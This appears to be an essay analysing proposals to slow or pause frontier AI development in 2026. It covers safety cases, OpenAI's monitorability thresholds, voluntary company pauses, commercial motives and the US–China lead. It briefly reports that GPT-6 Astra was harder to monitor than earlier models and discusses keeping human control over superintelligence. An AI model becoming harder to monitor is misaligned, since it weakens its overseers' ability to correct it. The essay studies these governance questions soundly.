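In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that this kind of pacing would fail at present because nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and would probably approve dangerous models. He also compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, because a company that has almost built a dangerous model may have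 its methods stolen even if it never deploys the model.

The objection about theft is weaker against Amodei's version, which covers training and security as well as deployment. The objection about evidence applies to both versions, and also to the risk limits that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues consider ideal if regulators can make them work. Their example is a rule that companies must keep the risk they cause to human existence below 1 per cent each month. Even if regulators could measure that, a company at the limit would cause a risk of about 11 per cent over a year.

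On 30 November, OpenAI proposed its own capability thresholds in *People must remain in control of the future*. It would set them partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word in a text. To pass the first threshold, a company would mainly have to show that people can still monitor its models. This could be difficult, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessors. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI did not say where the threshold should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Pachocki has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning.

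### What companies have done alone

OpenAI interrupted its work several times in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in training aimed at deployment, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It also held back its biggest training run for what Rodriguez describes as a few weeks, and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The September pause in training and evaluation came next, though the company's November essay does not give its length. At the end of September OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

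Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments (simulated tasks in which models learn by trial and error) for several weeks in the summer. In the autumn it delayed the full internal use of one frontier model. It has also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei on the "costly delays" this has caused, but notes that the company had kept releasing new versions of its Mythos and Fable models in recent months.

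These interruptions show that a leading company can survive stopping some of its work for weeks, but they provide much less evidence about whether it could stop for years. A company that holds back a model's release can also still use the model for its own research.

Not all competitors joined in. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Rodriguez notes that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. A company with that rule may become less careful because a rival has done so. OpenAI now says it wants shared standards because it cannot tell whether others are taking the same precautions.

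### Suspicions about motive and meaning

Some critics think the companies want a slowdown for commercial reasons. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, told his followers that regulating laboratories with large legal teams would let established companies write the rules and keep others out. He also objected that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could shut it down, according to Freedom Bunker. In June, Axios had predicted that critics would make similar accusations and accuse Anthropic of using frightening scenarios as marketing.

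Anthropic has money at stake. In September, Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* pointed out that each new capability can help justify a share sale, and Anthropic's sale was then approaching. Its shares fell below their initial price the week before Amodei's November essay, then rose about 8 per cent on the morning the essay came out. One morning's trading cannot show why he wrote the essay, or even why the shares rose.

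The details of his plan partly address Le Pogam's concerns. Small companies would be exempt until they came near the frontier, and a waiting period would hold back a company with the best model more than one that is catching up. The risk assessments and embedded evaluators would still burden a newcomer that reached the frontier with far less money than Anthropic. The concern about officials is harder to answer, because an agency that can block a model on unclear evidence could favour one company over another, which Westover also fears.

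Another complaint is that a slowdown could mean almost anything. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, writes that "no one knows what that means", although he expects governments to try it soon. He likes the idea of adjusting the speed of development but thinks a pause would be a mistake, because progress might later resume from a worse position. Vagueness also makes agreement look wider than it is. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that Musk did not endorse any particular policy when he replied to Amodei's September essay with "Dario is right". A 14-day wait and a cap that delays AI by a year are both slowdowns, but a company could sincerely support one and oppose the other.

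### How much time a lead over China provides

Amodei thinks American companies should not slow down alone if Chinese ones are free to continue. He would use chip controls and stronger protection against theft to widen the American lead over the next three to five years. He thinks a wider lead would leave more room to negotiate limits with China later.

He estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. He would like an extra year or two for alignment research, and the lead is too short for that unless China slows down too.

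If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies might slow too, even without an agreement, because they learn a great deal from them. Chinese companies train their models on the output of American models, copy methods that have already worked and sometimes get hold of secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow American companies so closely. If American companies released their models six months later, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from them. ChinaTalk concludes that release delays would probably preserve the lead, and that limits on computing power would shrink it but probably not eliminate it.

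This strengthens the case for an American slowdown of several months, but it does not make a slowdown of several years safe. If American companies stopped making progress, Chinese companies would eventually have nothing left to copy, but they would still make progress through their own discoveries. They could also increase their supply of chips during that time.

Lifland expects alignment to take much longer than any such lead, so he wants an early American pause and an international agreement. The AI Futures Project's Plan A is a joint American and Chinese pause of a couple of years, followed by further development under supervision. Its Plan S is the stricter MIRI treaty. Plan B, for use if the talks fail, combines slow American development with attempts to slow China down, by sabotage if necessary.

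Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* finds Plan A even more "pie-in-the-sky" because brave political leadership is so scarce. But it points out that the plan allows for enormous economic growth, since companies could spend the pause putting existing AI to use. Plan B creates a problem for the other two, because China's leaders may doubt that the United States wants a fair agreement if they know it is preparing to sabotage them. An early American pause could reassure them, as Lifland hopes, or persuade them to wait while their own companies catch up.

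The choice between Amodei's and Lifland's positions therefore depends mainly on how long alignment will take. If a year or two is enough, the United States might get much of that time from its lead and a modest slowdown. If alignment takes a decade, no plausible lead is long enough, and without a deal with China the United States would either lose the race or build AI before it is safe.

### Whether pacing undermines the infeasibility claim

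People who call a halt infeasible are asking for much of the oversight a halt would need. Amodei, for example, wants evaluators inside every frontier company and an agency that can block training. With those in place, the government could also enforce a domestic halt on the same companies.

In some ways, a halt would be simpler to enforce than a slowdown. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues think the American government could already order a temporary pause with almost no preparation, for example by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. Auditors would only have to check whether any research or training was happening. Under a 15 per cent cap they would have to sort thousands of jobs, and under a waiting period they would have to know what employees were using each model for. Amodei considers a global pause unlikely because it would be so hard to verify, but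 a global speed limit on recursive self-improvement would require inspectors to learn even more about what happens inside each company.

His position is stronger on politics. Companies and governments give up less in a slowdown than in a halt, so more of them may accept one. Cheating also gains them less when rivals are moving slowly than when rivals have stopped, so an agreement may survive with imperfect inspections. But no government has yet required companies to slow down, and Trump opposes binding rules. The evidence so far shows that companies will slow down briefly on their own, but not that they would accept a long slowdown or a halt.

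In the most dangerous cases, slowing development is nearly the same as stopping it. Under Amodei's last principle, a company whose safety work has fallen behind must not train a more capable model until that work catches up. OpenAI says it would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control. If alignment turned out to be very hard, both rules would require companies to stop for years, perhaps permanently. Anyone who thinks such a halt could not last must also expect these rules to fail when people need them most.
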